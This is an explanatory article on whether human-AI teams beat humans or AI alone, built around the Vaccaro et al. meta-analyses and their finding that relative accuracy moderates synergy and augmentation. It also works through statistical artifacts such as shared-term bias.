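# Relative human and AI accuracy as a moderator of human-AI team performance

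## What does it mean for AI to help or hurt a human-AI team?

In research on AI-assisted decisions, a human-AI team is usually one person who sees an AI system's advice about a case and then makes the final decision. The case might be a photograph of a skin lesion, a video that could be a deepfake, or a defendant who might be arrested again. Whether the advice improves the decision may depend on relative accuracy, which is whether the human or the AI performs better on the task alone, and by how much. Statisticians call a variable a moderator if the size or direction of an effect changes with it. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested relative accuracy as one of several moderators in a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 106 experiments.

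### The usual experiment

Each experiment of this type produces three scores on the same task. People work through a set of cases unaided, which gives the human-alone score. The researchers mark the AI's own answers against the known correct ones, which gives the AI-alone score. People then work through cases with the AI's advice and make the decisions themselves, which gives the team's score. Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments that reported all three scores. In more than 95% of the systems they collected, the human made the final decision.

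To score the human alone, researchers average each participant's results over the cases and then average across participants, so the score may be 70% even if no participant scored 70%. In some experiments the same people work both with and without the AI, and in others separate groups do. Some experiments also use simulated advice instead of a real AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental papers and found that about a third did this.

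Designs also differ in when the advice appears. In a one-step design, participants see the case and the advice together. In a two-step design, they answer first, then see the advice and may revise their answer. The extra step matters because it records what they thought before seeing the advice. The two-step design follows psychology's judge-advisor framework. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how researchers long used this framework to study advice from one human to another. Twenty of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis's review used two or more steps.

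### Two baselines

With three scores in hand, there is more than one way to ask whether the AI helped. Two measures dominate:

- human augmentation = team − human alone
- human-AI synergy = team − the better of human alone and AI alone

A team can show positive augmentation and negative synergy at the same time. Suppose, as an invented example, that hospital staff look at X-rays and say whether a bone is broken. The staff alone are right 70% of the time, the AI alone is right 80% of the time, and staff with the AI's advice are right 77% of the time. Augmentation is 77 − 70, a gain of 7 percentage points, and synergy is 77 − 80, a loss of 3 points. The AI's advice makes the staff more accurate, but letting the AI decide alone would be more accurate still. A claim that the team "does worse" is therefore meaningless unless it states the baseline.

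Which baseline to use depends on the available alternatives. If a hospital may not let software make the diagnosis, the useful comparison is between staff with the tool and staff without it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend augmentation for such settings, where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites the European AI Act as a law that calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. Oversight need not mean that a person decides every case, but where it does, the relevant comparison is 77 against 70. A firm that sorts holiday photographs has no such constraint and can use the human, the AI or the pair. Unless the pair beats both, the firm would get better accuracy from whichever is stronger alone.

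Many researchers call positive synergy "complementarity". Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it as a yes-or-no property that a team has on a set of cases if its error is smaller than both the human's and the AI's. They also list the measure's limitations. It is relative, so a team that performs poorly can still qualify if the human and the AI each perform worse. It excludes the time and effort that collaboration takes, and a gain on the whole set of cases can hide losses for some group within it. It also can't be computed when the decision is made, because the calculation requires the right answers.

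### Combining many experiments

Percentage points are easy to read, but experiments do not all measure accuracy. Some record the size of an error, or a quality rating, or the time taken. To put the results on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used an effect size called Hedges' g. It takes the difference between two conditions and divides it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average:

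g = J × (team average − baseline average) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation combines the spread in the two conditions. J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples exaggerating the raw ratio. It is roughly 1 − 3/(4d − 1), where d is the total number of participants minus two. If the X-ray staff's scores have a standard deviation of 14 points, the 7-point augmentation is 0.50 before the correction and, with ten people in each condition, 0.48 after it. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Where a lower number means better performance, such as time taken, the analysts flip the sign so that a positive g always means the team did better.

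Cochrane, which publishes a handbook for reviews of health research, cautions that standardizing treats differences in the spread of scores as differences in measuring scale, when they may be real differences between groups of people. If the staff had been a more uniform group, with a standard deviation of 7 points, the same 7-point improvement would have counted as 1.0 before correction, twice as large.

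The next step is to average the results. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method, which weights each result by its precision, or 1 divided by the square of its standard error. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For example, if one experiment has g = 0.6 with a standard error of 0.1, and another has g = −0.2 with a standard error of 0.2, their weights are 100 and 25, and the average is (60 − 5)/125, or 0.44.

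That calculation makes sense if both experiments estimate the same true effect, which is hard to believe when one involves dermatologists and the other students judging hotel reviews. A random-effects model instead assumes that each experiment has its own true effect, drawn from a distribution, and estimates the mean of that distribution. The analyst adds the variance between experiments to each squared standard error before computing the weights. If that variance is 0.16, the weights in the example become about 5.9 and 5.0, and the average falls to 0.23. The more precise experiment now counts for only a little more than the other, because even a precise estimate of its true effect provides information about only one draw from the distribution.

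Heterogeneity is variation in the true effects, beyond what chance would produce, and it can matter more than the average effect. A between-experiment variance of 0.16 means a standard deviation of 0.4, so about 95% of true effects would lie between −0.55 and 1.01, and more than a quarter would be losses even though the average is a gain. A confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average, so it can be very narrow even when the true effects vary widely. Analysts often report I², the percentage of the variation in results that comes from heterogeneity rather than chance. Because I² is a share, it can change even when the spread of true effects does not. In this example, it is 80% with a typical sampling variance of 0.04, but 94% with larger experiments and a sampling variance of 0.01.

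One experiment often yields several effect sizes, which may not be independent. Suppose researchers test three versions of the AI's advice and compare each with the same group of people working unaided. If that group happens to perform unusually badly, all three versions will look better than they are. An analyst who treats the three results as independent evidence will then be too confident in the average. The same problem arises when researchers score one set of participants on two measures, such as accuracy and speed.

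Keeping only one result per experiment discards information. Assink and Wibbelink (2016), in *Fitting three-level meta-analytic models in R*, recommend a model that keeps all the results and splits their variation into three parts: chance error in each result, differences between results from the same study, and differences between studies. Vaccaro and colleagues fitted such a model to their 370 effect sizes, grouped by experiment. They also computed standard errors that account for the overlap when several treatments share a comparison group.

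To ask why effects differ, analysts use meta-regression. It resembles ordinary regression, except that each data point is a result from a study and more precise results count for more. In its simplest form,

effect size = a + b × study characteristic + unexplained variation

If the characteristic is the accuracy gap (the AI's score minus the human's), b is the change in the average effect for each extra point of gap. If it is a category, coded 1 where the AI was more accurate and 0 where the human was, b is the difference in average effect between the two groups of experiments. If b is clearly different from zero, relative accuracy is a moderator in the statistical sense, which is a weaker claim than saying it causes the effect to change. As Deeks and colleagues stress, researchers don't assign people at random to different experiments, even though they may assign them at random to conditions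 within one.

### Reliance and discernment

Team scores leave open what the person did with the advice. Reliance is how far a person's decisions follow it. Raees and Papangelis separate this from trust, which is an attitude: someone may distrust a system and still follow it for want of anything better. In a two-step experiment, reliance becomes visible when the first answer and the advice disagree. On a question with two possible answers, there are four outcomes, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes under slightly different names:

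| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Stays right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes to wrong | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changes to right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Stays wrong | Underreliance |

Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Discernment is the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. It differs from a general willingness to follow advice, and Berger and colleagues model the two separately. A person who accepts all advice never underrelies but has no discernment. One simple measure of discernment is how often a person adopts the AI's answer when it is right minus how often they adopt it when it is wrong, counting only cases where they initially disagreed with the AI.

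Adding numbers to the X-ray example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that out of 100 X-rays, the human and the AI are both right on 60 and both wrong on 10, only the human is right on 10, and only the AI is right on 20. The human then gets 70 right and the AI 80, as before. Two staff members, Ana and Ben, each have this record and keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it. When the AI disagrees, Ana switches 70% of the time, whether the AI is right or wrong. She gains 14 of the 20 X-rays that only the AI had right and loses 7 of the 10 that only she had right, so she finishes with 60 + 14 + 3 = 77. Ben switches on only 7 of the 20 where the AI is right but never switches when it is wrong, so he also finishes with 60 + 7 + 10 = 77.

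Their team scores are identical, but Ana relies heavily on the AI and shows no discernment by this measure, while Ben is stubborn but never misled. Training that suited Ana would therefore not help Ben. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that team accuracy cannot diagnose such behaviour, since the same gain can come from adopting correct advice more often or from better telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

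How much overreliance researchers find also depends on how they define it. Some count every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. By that rule Ben follows wrong advice on 10 of 20 occasions, though the AI never led him to change an answer. One-step experiments cannot distinguish mistakes caused by the advice from mistakes the person had already made, because they do not record the person's first answer.

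### Studies, persons and decisions

"AI helps when it is more accurate than people" can mean at least three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that relative accuracy moderates team performance may be about differences between studies. On this reading, augmentation is larger, on average, in experiments where the AI outscored the participants than in experiments where it did not. Published averages are enough to test this, but an analysis of them treats the X-ray experiment as a single data point, "AI ahead by 10 points", even if the participants' accuracy ranged from 55% to 85% and the best were more accurate than the AI.

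As a claim about individuals, the sentence means that, among participants who did the same task with the same AI, those who score 55% alone gain more from the advice than those who score 85%. Testing this requires each participant's scores with and without the AI. Inferring it from the averages of different studies risks the ecological fallacy, because a relation among groups need not hold among the individuals in them.

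The claim may also concern single decisions, for instance that people who are less accurate than the AI switch to its answer mainly when it is right. Even a complete set of each person's scores is not enough to test such a claim. Ana and Ben have the same accuracy alone and the same gain from the AI, so the difference between them shows only in the record of first answer, advice and final answer on each X-ray.

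## What did the pooled studies find?

The main evidence that results differ between studies comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in Nature Human Behaviour. They found that human-AI teams did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever partner was better alone. Teams did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner, but better than either partner alone when the human was stronger.

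### Which experiments the analysis covers

In July 2023 Vaccaro and colleagues searched three research databases for experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. They also followed citations to and from the papers they accepted. The search returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified, and these contain the 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

To be included, a paper had to report all three scores from an original experiment and be published in English in a peer-reviewed publication. It also had to give the number of participants and the standard deviation in each condition, or enough information to calculate them. If a paper gave only a graph, the analysts asked its authors for the numbers and, if nobody replied, used software to measure them from the graph.

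The requirement for all three scores excludes experiments that don't report how the AI does by itself, which is often the case when researchers only want to know whether an assistant improves people's work. It also excludes tasks that a person or an AI cannot do at all without the other. Of the 370 effect sizes, 336 come from tasks where participants picked from a set of options or gave a number, and only 34 come from open-ended work such as writing. In 65 cases the AI was simulated. The participants included doctors, students and crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay.

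### The overall averages

The average team performed slightly worse than the better of its two partners alone, with an effect size of g = −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Compared with the human alone, the team showed a medium to large gain of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). In the paper's supplement, the average effect was 0.30 compared with the AI alone, with an interval that includes zero (−0.03 to 0.62), and 1.14 compared with the worse of the two partners.

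Teams can come out ahead of humans on average, and perhaps ahead of AI on average, yet behind the better of the two, because the better partner is not the same one in every experiment. Suppose that in one experiment the AI is stronger, and the team scores 0.5 below the AI and 0.7 above the human. In another the human is stronger, and the team scores 0.3 above the human and 1.5 above the AI. The team's average is then 0.5 against humans and 0.5 against AI, but −0.1 against the better partner. *When humans and AI work best together*, an article from MIT Sloan, the business school where the work was done, describes the overall result as teams beating humans alone but not AI alone. That is a fair description of the 0.30, but the −0.23 compares teams with the better partner in each experiment.

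The two main averages are stable. When Vaccaro and colleagues grouped the results by paper instead of by experiment, they got −0.22 and 0.65. Without outliers the averages were −0.25 and 0.60, and without the effect sizes they had to estimate, −0.21 and 0.64. The synergy average stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when they left out any one effect size, experiment or paper.

The augmentation average of 0.64 may also be somewhat too high, because less precise experiments tended to show larger gains over the human alone. This pattern can arise when small experiments with disappointing results are never published. The same tests showed no such pattern for synergy. The analysts did not correct for it because they judged that many of the available corrections adjust too far.

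Neither average is much help in predicting how a particular team will perform, because the true effects vary widely. For synergy, I² was 97.7% and the variance of the true effects was 1.19, a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the true effects follow a bell curve around −0.23, roughly 42% of them are gains. Similarly, the team beat both partners in 140 (44%) of the 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored on accuracy.

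Differences between experiments accounted for 74% of the variation in synergy, and differences between results from the same experiment accounted for 24%. Characteristics that vary from study to study might therefore explain much of the variation in synergy. For augmentation, the shares were 50% and 44%. A characteristic that is the same throughout an experiment can't explain the 44%, which lay between different treatments or measures within a single experiment.

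The averages also depend on which forms of collaboration researchers happened to test, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) responds to this limitation by calling for experiments that explicitly address how people learn. It also notes that synergy is well documented when independent human and AI judgments are combined statistically, with no interaction between the two.

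### Results by who was better alone

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for sources of the variation by running a separate meta-regression for each of several study characteristics. For relative accuracy, they split the effect sizes into two groups, according to whether the AI or the human scored better on average when working alone. This split ignores the size of the gap, so an AI that leads by one point counts the same as one that leads by thirty. The groups also include the minority of results that measure something other than accuracy.

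They then repeated the analysis with a separate model for each group. The table gives both sets of averages, with 95% confidence intervals for the joint model.

| Better alone | Effect sizes | Synergy, joint model | Augmentation, joint model | Synergy, separate models | Augmentation, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) | −0.53 | 0.73 |
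| Human | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) | 0.39 | 0.39 |

In the joint model, the two groups differ by one standard deviation in synergy and by about a third of one in augmentation (p < 0.001 for both), but in opposite directions. Where the AI was stronger, people gained more from its advice, but the team fell further short of the better partner. People improved in both groups, so the lower synergy with a stronger AI does not mean that the AI was bad for the people using it.

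An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), cited as an example by Vaccaro and colleagues, shows the same pattern. The researchers used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Working with the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points on reviews and 9 points on birds, but only on birds did the team do better than both people alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, but these scores are not enough to tell whether that is the reason.

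In the bottom row of the table, the human is the better partner, so synergy (team minus the better of the two) and augmentation (team minus human) are the same comparison. The figures of 0.46 and 0.40 are estimates of the same effect from two different models. When the analysts fitted a model to these 121 effect sizes alone, both estimates were 0.39.

The discrepancy probably comes from the variance between experiments, which a joint model estimates once for both groups. Among the AI-stronger results, the variance of the true effects is 1.25 for synergy but only 0.31 for augmentation, so the joint synergy model applies a much larger variance to the human-stronger results as well. This gives the results more equal weights and shifts the average. The 0.39 figure is therefore probably safer, since it does not depend on how much results vary in the other group.

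The split also explains the average of 0.30 against the AI alone. The team scored 0.53 below the AI when the AI was stronger and 2.20 above it when the human was stronger, so the average doesn't represent either group.

Relative accuracy accounts for less than a fifth of the variance in synergy and less than a tenth of the variance in augmentation, estimated roughly from the within-group variances in the supplement. Splitting the results by whether the human or the AI was better alone lowers the variance in synergy from 1.19 to about 1.0, when each group is weighted by its number of effect sizes.

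The pattern has many exceptions. If the true effects follow a bell curve within each group, nearly a third of those in the AI-stronger group are gains over both partners, despite the average loss, and more than a quarter of those in the human-stronger group are losses. A manager who knows only that the AI is more accurate than the staff can't safely infer that the team will do worse than the AI. Other characteristics, including the type of task, were also associated with differences in synergy, and they overlap with relative accuracy.

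### How relative accuracy entered the analysis

Researchers preregister an analysis by recording their plan before they see the data, which makes it harder to pick whichever comparison looks best afterwards. Vaccaro and colleagues preregistered their review, and the supplement's table of moderators uses a star to mark those in the plan. Eight of the eleven moderators have a star, but "Who Performed Better?" is not among them.

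According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the manuscript that reviewers read in spring 2023 proposed a new test for human-AI systems, applied it to 25 published papers, and reported experiments in which people wrote web-page code with the language model GPT-3. One reviewer thought the review of published papers was the best part and asked for "a correlational analysis of the features of the studies" that do and don't produce complementarity, but did not single out relative accuracy. The authors then dropped the coding experiments, expanded the review to 74 papers, and added the moderator analyses.

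Another reviewer in that first round did raise relative accuracy, arguing that either the human or the AI usually dominates a task, so their collaboration is unlikely to improve average performance. The reviewer also argued that researchers tend to study tasks on which AI does well. The final data fit this second point, since the AI outperformed the human in two-thirds of the effect sizes, but they fit the first point less well. In their reply, the authors listed experiments in which the team had beaten both partners.

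A reviewer who joined for the revised version asked for separate synergy and augmentation results for cases where the human was stronger and cases where the AI was stronger, because the grouped synergy figure "masks important information". According to Nature Human Behaviour, the authors then added the separate models and their variances to the supplement. Without these additions, readers could not easily see that 0.46 and 0.40 describe the same comparison, or how much variation remains within each group.

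The term "augmentation" also dates from this round of review. The authors had called a gain over the human alone "weak synergy". The reviewer who had asked for the correlational analysis objected that a strong AI raising a weaker human's performance is no more synergistic than using Google or Photoshop, because only the human benefits.

The missing star is a reason to worry about the flexibility of the analysis, more than about chance. The difference in synergy (F = 81.79, with 1 and 104 degrees of freedom) is far too large to be a lucky result from running eleven tests. But the analysts could have used the size of the accuracy gap instead of its direction, or set aside near ties, and without a plan on record it is hard to know whether they considered these alternatives. The robustness checks they describe do not help much, because they concern the overall averages and not the contrast between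 the two groups.

### An automated update on generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were classifiers and other predictive models that predate today's chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) studied generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They excluded simple predictive models and simulated AI, so the two analyses share almost no experiments, although they come from the same team and use the same statistical model.

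AI agents did most of the searching, screening and data extraction. The initial set of papers came from two databases and twelve earlier reviews, and an agent then followed the citations in both directions from every paper that passed screening. By October 26, 2026, the search had found 15,495 records. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 records. GPT-6 Astra then looked for the full texts, accepted 420 papers and extracted their averages, standard deviations and sample sizes. The system repeats the search on a schedule, so the results on its website will change as new papers appear.

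The researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each of three stages (screening, full-text review and extraction), which they describe as a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. They also had a model from another company, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, re-examine 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. Finding no such errors in 30 papers is reassuring, but they could still occur in almost one paper in ten, and two AI models may misread the same table in the same way.

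Vaccaro and colleagues also relaxed the earlier sample's inclusion rule, so a paper needed scores only for the human alone and the team. This gave them 1,955 effect sizes for augmentation, with an average of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), somewhat below the 2024 average of 0.64. Less precise experiments again showed larger gains.

Calculating synergy still required the score of the AI working alone, which was available for only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments. The average synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), or −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. An average loss has therefore appeared in two sets of experiments with little overlap. It is unclear whether the loss has grown, because the difference between −0.23 and −0.35 is about the size of its standard error.

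Even a real change in that average might not mean that people had become worse at working with AI, because the average also depends on how many experiments fall into each group. The 2024 averages were −0.54 for the AI-stronger group and 0.46 for the other. With two-thirds of the results in the AI-stronger group, a simple weighted average is about −0.21. If 80% were in that group, it would be −0.34, even if team performance within each group stayed the same. Such a shift would be unsurprising as AI systems improve.

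The 2026 evidence on relative accuracy itself is more limited. Among the experiments that measured the AI alone, teams outperformed humans by a wide margin where the AI was stronger but not where the human was stronger (p = 0.007). This agrees with the augmentation column of the 2024 table. The paper's text does not report a matching test for synergy, so it does not show whether the 2024 synergy result, a loss where the AI was stronger and a gain where the human was stronger, also holds for generative AI.

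There is even a hint that the gain may be weaker. When the human is the better partner, augmentation and synergy both compare the team with the human alone, so a team that doesn't beat the human by a wide margin doesn't beat the better partner by a wide margin either. In 2024 the margin over the better partner in such cases was about 0.4. "Not a wide margin" could mean a small gain, no gain or a loss, and these have very different implications for the idea that teams do best when the human is stronger.

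Vaccaro and colleagues call their moderator analyses exploratory. They ran many of them without correcting for the number of tests, and some results differ from those of the 2024 analysis. For example, explanations of the AI's output made no clear difference in 2024 but were associated with larger augmentation in the new analysis. This could reflect a difference between older and newer AI, or it could be the instability expected when analysts test characteristics one at a time across very different experiments.

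### Reviews of clinical AI

Other teams have pooled comparable experiments in medicine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed studies of clinicians who worked with language models. In the studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians with the model did not always outperform it. This is consistent with an average loss of synergy, but it doesn't show how often teams outperformed the model or whether those teams had the stronger clinicians. The reviewers call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

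This review isn't fully independent of the 2026 update either, because Vaccaro and colleagues used it as one of the twelve sources for their initial set of papers. Wang and colleagues also found factual errors that a single performance score can hide. Working with the model improved the quality of clinical documentation, but these errors remained common, at roughly 26% to 36%.

*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu et al., 2025) analysed data from 52 clinical studies and also found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician and AI together rarely outperform the better of the two alone. Clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case alone before seeing the output. The two-step design, which reveals the most about reliance on AI, may therefore show smaller benefits.

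They also found that junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. If juniors are less accurate on their own, this matches the finding in both meta-analyses that augmentation was larger when the AI was the stronger partner. But seniority is only a proxy for accuracy, and the larger gain for juniors does not show whether their teams came closer to the AI's own score than seniors' teams did.

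## How much of the pattern follows from how the outcomes are calculated?

Some of the pattern would appear even if people used AI advice the same way in every experiment, because the moderator and both outcomes are calculated partly from the same scores. The human-alone and AI-alone scores determine which partner counts as stronger, and they are also the baselines for augmentation and synergy.

### A weighted-average model

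A toy model, invented for this illustration, shows how far the arithmetic alone can go. It treats the team's score as a weighted average of the two partners' scores, plus a gain from choosing well case by case:

team = w × human + (1 − w) × AI + c

On questions with two possible answers, w is the share of disagreements in which the person keeps their own answer, so a high w means low reliance on the AI. The gain c is positive if the person switches to the AI's answer more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong, zero if they switch equally often in both cases, and negative if they switch more often when the AI is wrong.

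Subtracting the human's score, and then the AI's, gives

team − human = c + (1 − w) × (AI − human)

team − AI = c − w × (AI − human)

The first line is always augmentation. Synergy is the second line where the AI is stronger and the first line where the human is. Suppose that w is 0.75, c is 4 points, and one partner leads the other by 10 points:

| Stronger partner | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
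|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 70 | 80 | 76.5 | +6.5 | −3.5 |
| Human | 80 | 70 | 81.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

People gain more from the stronger AI, but the team beats both partners only when the human is stronger. Both differences match the direction of those in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, even though reliance (w) and the gain from choosing well (c) are the same in both rows.

The augmentation result follows almost automatically from how augmentation is calculated. When the gaps are equal in size, augmentation is larger in the AI-stronger row by 2 × (1 − w) × gap, which is positive unless people ignore the AI completely.

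The synergy result needs the further assumption that w is above 0.5, because synergy is higher in the human-stronger row by (2w − 1) × gap. At w = 0.5, synergy is −1 in both rows. At w = 0.25 the pattern reverses, and synergy is +1.5 where the AI is stronger and −3.5 where the human is. So the definition of synergy doesn't guarantee that teams fall short of a stronger AI and beat a weaker one. That pattern would follow if people mostly stick to their own answers, and it could also arise if the AI's leads tend to be larger than people's.

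Whether the team beats both partners depends on the size of the lead as well as its direction. With w = 0.75 and c = 4, it does so when the AI leads by less than 5.3 points or the human leads by less than 16. Coding the moderator only by which partner is more accurate groups an AI lead of 2 points, where this team shows synergy, with a lead of 20, where it scores 11 points below the AI alone.

If c is zero, synergy is never positive, because an average of two scores can't exceed the higher one. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, proved a more general version of this. They divided a task into types of case, on which the human and the algorithm may have different error rates, and assumed that the team's error rate on each type lies between the human's and the algorithm's. Under that assumption, a team that gives the human the same weight on every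 type can't beat both partners.

Vaccaro and colleagues correctly argue from this result that simple averaging can't explain the gains in their human-stronger group, because those gains require a positive c. They also suspect that more accurate people know better when to trust the AI. That would make c larger where the human is stronger, but the averages could arise without that difference in c.

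Vaccaro and colleagues use an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong on fake reviews and birds as an illustration. The team scored 69% on reviews and 90% on birds, and a single pair of values, w = 0.81 and c = 10.5, reproduces both scores. This fit is not evidence that w and c were the same on both tasks, because two equations in two unknowns nearly always have a solution. But the scores are no reason to think that people judged the AI's advice better on birds than on reviews.

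The model averages the scores of the person and the AI, but people sometimes average the answers themselves. If someone estimates a house price 10% too high and the AI estimates it 10% too low, the midpoint is exactly right, even if the person gives the AI the same weight every time. That gain would be part of c in the model, so a positive c for numerical estimates does not necessarily mean that the person chose well.

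### What three averages cannot separate

Putting the X-ray example's scores (human 70, AI 80, team 77) into the model gives c = 10w − 3, so many pairs of w and c fit the same scores. Ana, who kept her own answer in 30% of disagreements, has w = 0.3 and c = 0. Ben, who kept his in 23 of 30, has w = 0.77 and c = 4.7. We therefore can't use the three average scores alone to distinguish an experiment where everyone behaves like Ana from one where everyone behaves like Ben.

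Measuring reliance as well still leaves a wide range of possible team scores. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow 66.7% of its recommendations. The team scores 100% if the rejected recommendations are all incorrect, but only 33.3% if they are all correct.

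The value of c also depends on more than how well people judge advice. Donahue and colleagues describe three imaginary teams in which a doctor grades the severity of a disease with an algorithm's help. In all three, the doctor alone is off by 0.75 grades on average, the algorithm alone is off by 0.5, and the average weight on the doctor is one half. The teams' average errors are 0.79, 0.53 and 0.45. The first doctor relies on their own judgement mainly for the records where the algorithm is better, so the team does worse than either partner. The second and third doctors use identical weights. The third team does better only because its doctor and algorithm differ more on each type of record, so choosing well between them reduces the error more.

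The same thing happens with yes-or-no questions. With discernment measured as in the X-ray example, the model's c works out as

c = discernment × 2 × (only human right × only AI right) / (only human right + only AI right)

For Ben, c is 0.35 × 2 × (10 × 20)/30, or 4.7 points. If his discernment were the same but he alone got only 2 X-rays right and the AI alone got 12 right, the gap would still be 10 points, but c would be only 1.2. The gain depends on error overlap, which is how often the human and the AI are wrong on the same cases.

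Separating reliance from discernment requires case-by-case records. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use such data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, which is 1 − w in the toy model. They then split the team's shortfall into the loss that even the ideal decision-maker would suffer if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did, and the remainder, which they call discrimination loss and which comes from following the AI on the wrong cases.

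The meta-analysis can't make this split because its dataset holds only the average score in each condition, as Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a re-analysis of the same 370 effect sizes. Only some of the original studies share their data openly, and even fewer share enough to reconstruct participants' choices on each case.

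### When the same noisy score enters twice

So far the scores have been treated as exact, but in practice the human-alone score comes from a limited number of people. If an experiment's unaided group happens to be weak, its low score makes the AI look stronger relative to humans and also makes augmentation look larger. This is shared-term bias, a spurious relation that arises when the same noisy measurement is used to calculate both the moderator and the outcome.

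To isolate the effect of noise in the human-alone score, suppose that in every experiment the human, the AI and the team all have a true accuracy of 75%, so there are no real gains or losses. Separate groups work with and without the AI. Only the human-alone score is noisy, with a standard error of 3 points, about what 22 people would give if their scores had a standard deviation of 14.

In half of these experiments, the human appears weaker than the AI, with an average score of 72.6%, because normally distributed errors average about 0.8 standard errors in size. The team then appears to outperform the human by 2.4 points. In the other half, the human appears stronger, averaging 77.4%, and the team appears to do 2.4 points worse than the human. The baseline for synergy in the first half is the AI's exact score, so measured synergy is correctly zero. In the second half, the baseline is the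 inflated human score, so measured synergy is −2.4 points.

Noise in the human-alone score therefore produces a pattern like the one observed for augmentation, but it weakens the synergy pattern. If this were the only source of error, the true difference in synergy between the two groups would be larger than the observed one.

The AI's score can also be noisy, for example when researchers measure it on different cases from those that participants see. The AI then tends to look stronger than the human when its score is too high. The next table shows the spurious results, in points, when the human's score, the AI's score or both have a standard error of 3.

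| Noisy score | Augmentation, AI looks stronger | Augmentation, human looks stronger | Synergy, AI looks stronger | Synergy, human looks stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | +2.4 | −2.4 | 0 | −2.4 |
| AI only | 0 | 0 | −2.4 | 0 |
| Both | +1.7 | −1.7 | −1.7 | −1.7 |

Noise in only the AI's score produces a pattern that resembles the synergy pattern. When the human's and the AI's scores are equally noisy, the difference in synergy disappears but the difference in augmentation remains. Noise in the team's score adds uncertainty but no bias, because it doesn't affect which partner looks stronger.

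Average synergy is negative in every row, although no team has a true synergy loss. The higher of two noisy scores is too high on average, because the partner whose error was more favorable is more likely to come out ahead. The baseline averages 76.2 instead of 75 with noise in one score, and 76.7 with noise in both. This is a form of regression to the mean, and the partner that looked better would probably do slightly worse if the experiment were repeated. Some of the overall synergy loss in the meta-analysis may come from this bias, though it shrinks quickly when one partner is clearly ahead.

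If researchers score the AI on exactly the cases that participants see, the score is exact for those cases, and if the AI happens to do well on them, the team also gets better advice. But the score is only an estimate of the AI's accuracy on the task as a whole. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some studies measured accuracy on as many as 500 images and others on as few as 15. If an AI's true accuracy is 75%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2 percentage points on 500 randomly chosen images and about 11 points on 15. The meta-analysis weights results by the variation among participants, so it doesn't account for this difference.

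Within-subject designs change the bias again. In 198 of the 370 effect sizes, the same people worked with and without the AI. If those people happen to be weak at the task, their scores fall both alone and with the AI. If the weakness carries over completely, it cancels out of augmentation. But it also pulls the team below the AI in the experiments where the AI looks stronger, so the spurious results are now in the table's "AI only" row. A within-subject design therefore limits bias in the augmentation comparison better than in the synergy comparison.

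Luck on individual questions is less likely to carry over to the team score if people see different cases with and without the AI. Berger and colleagues found that participants typically completed 30 trials. On 30 questions, someone with a true accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 8 points, which falls to 1.7 points when averaged over 22 people. The rest of the 3-point error carries over to the team score and cancels out, so the spurious augmentation would be about 0.8 points instead of 2.4. It would be smaller still in a two-step experiment, because people often keep a lucky first guess as their final answer.

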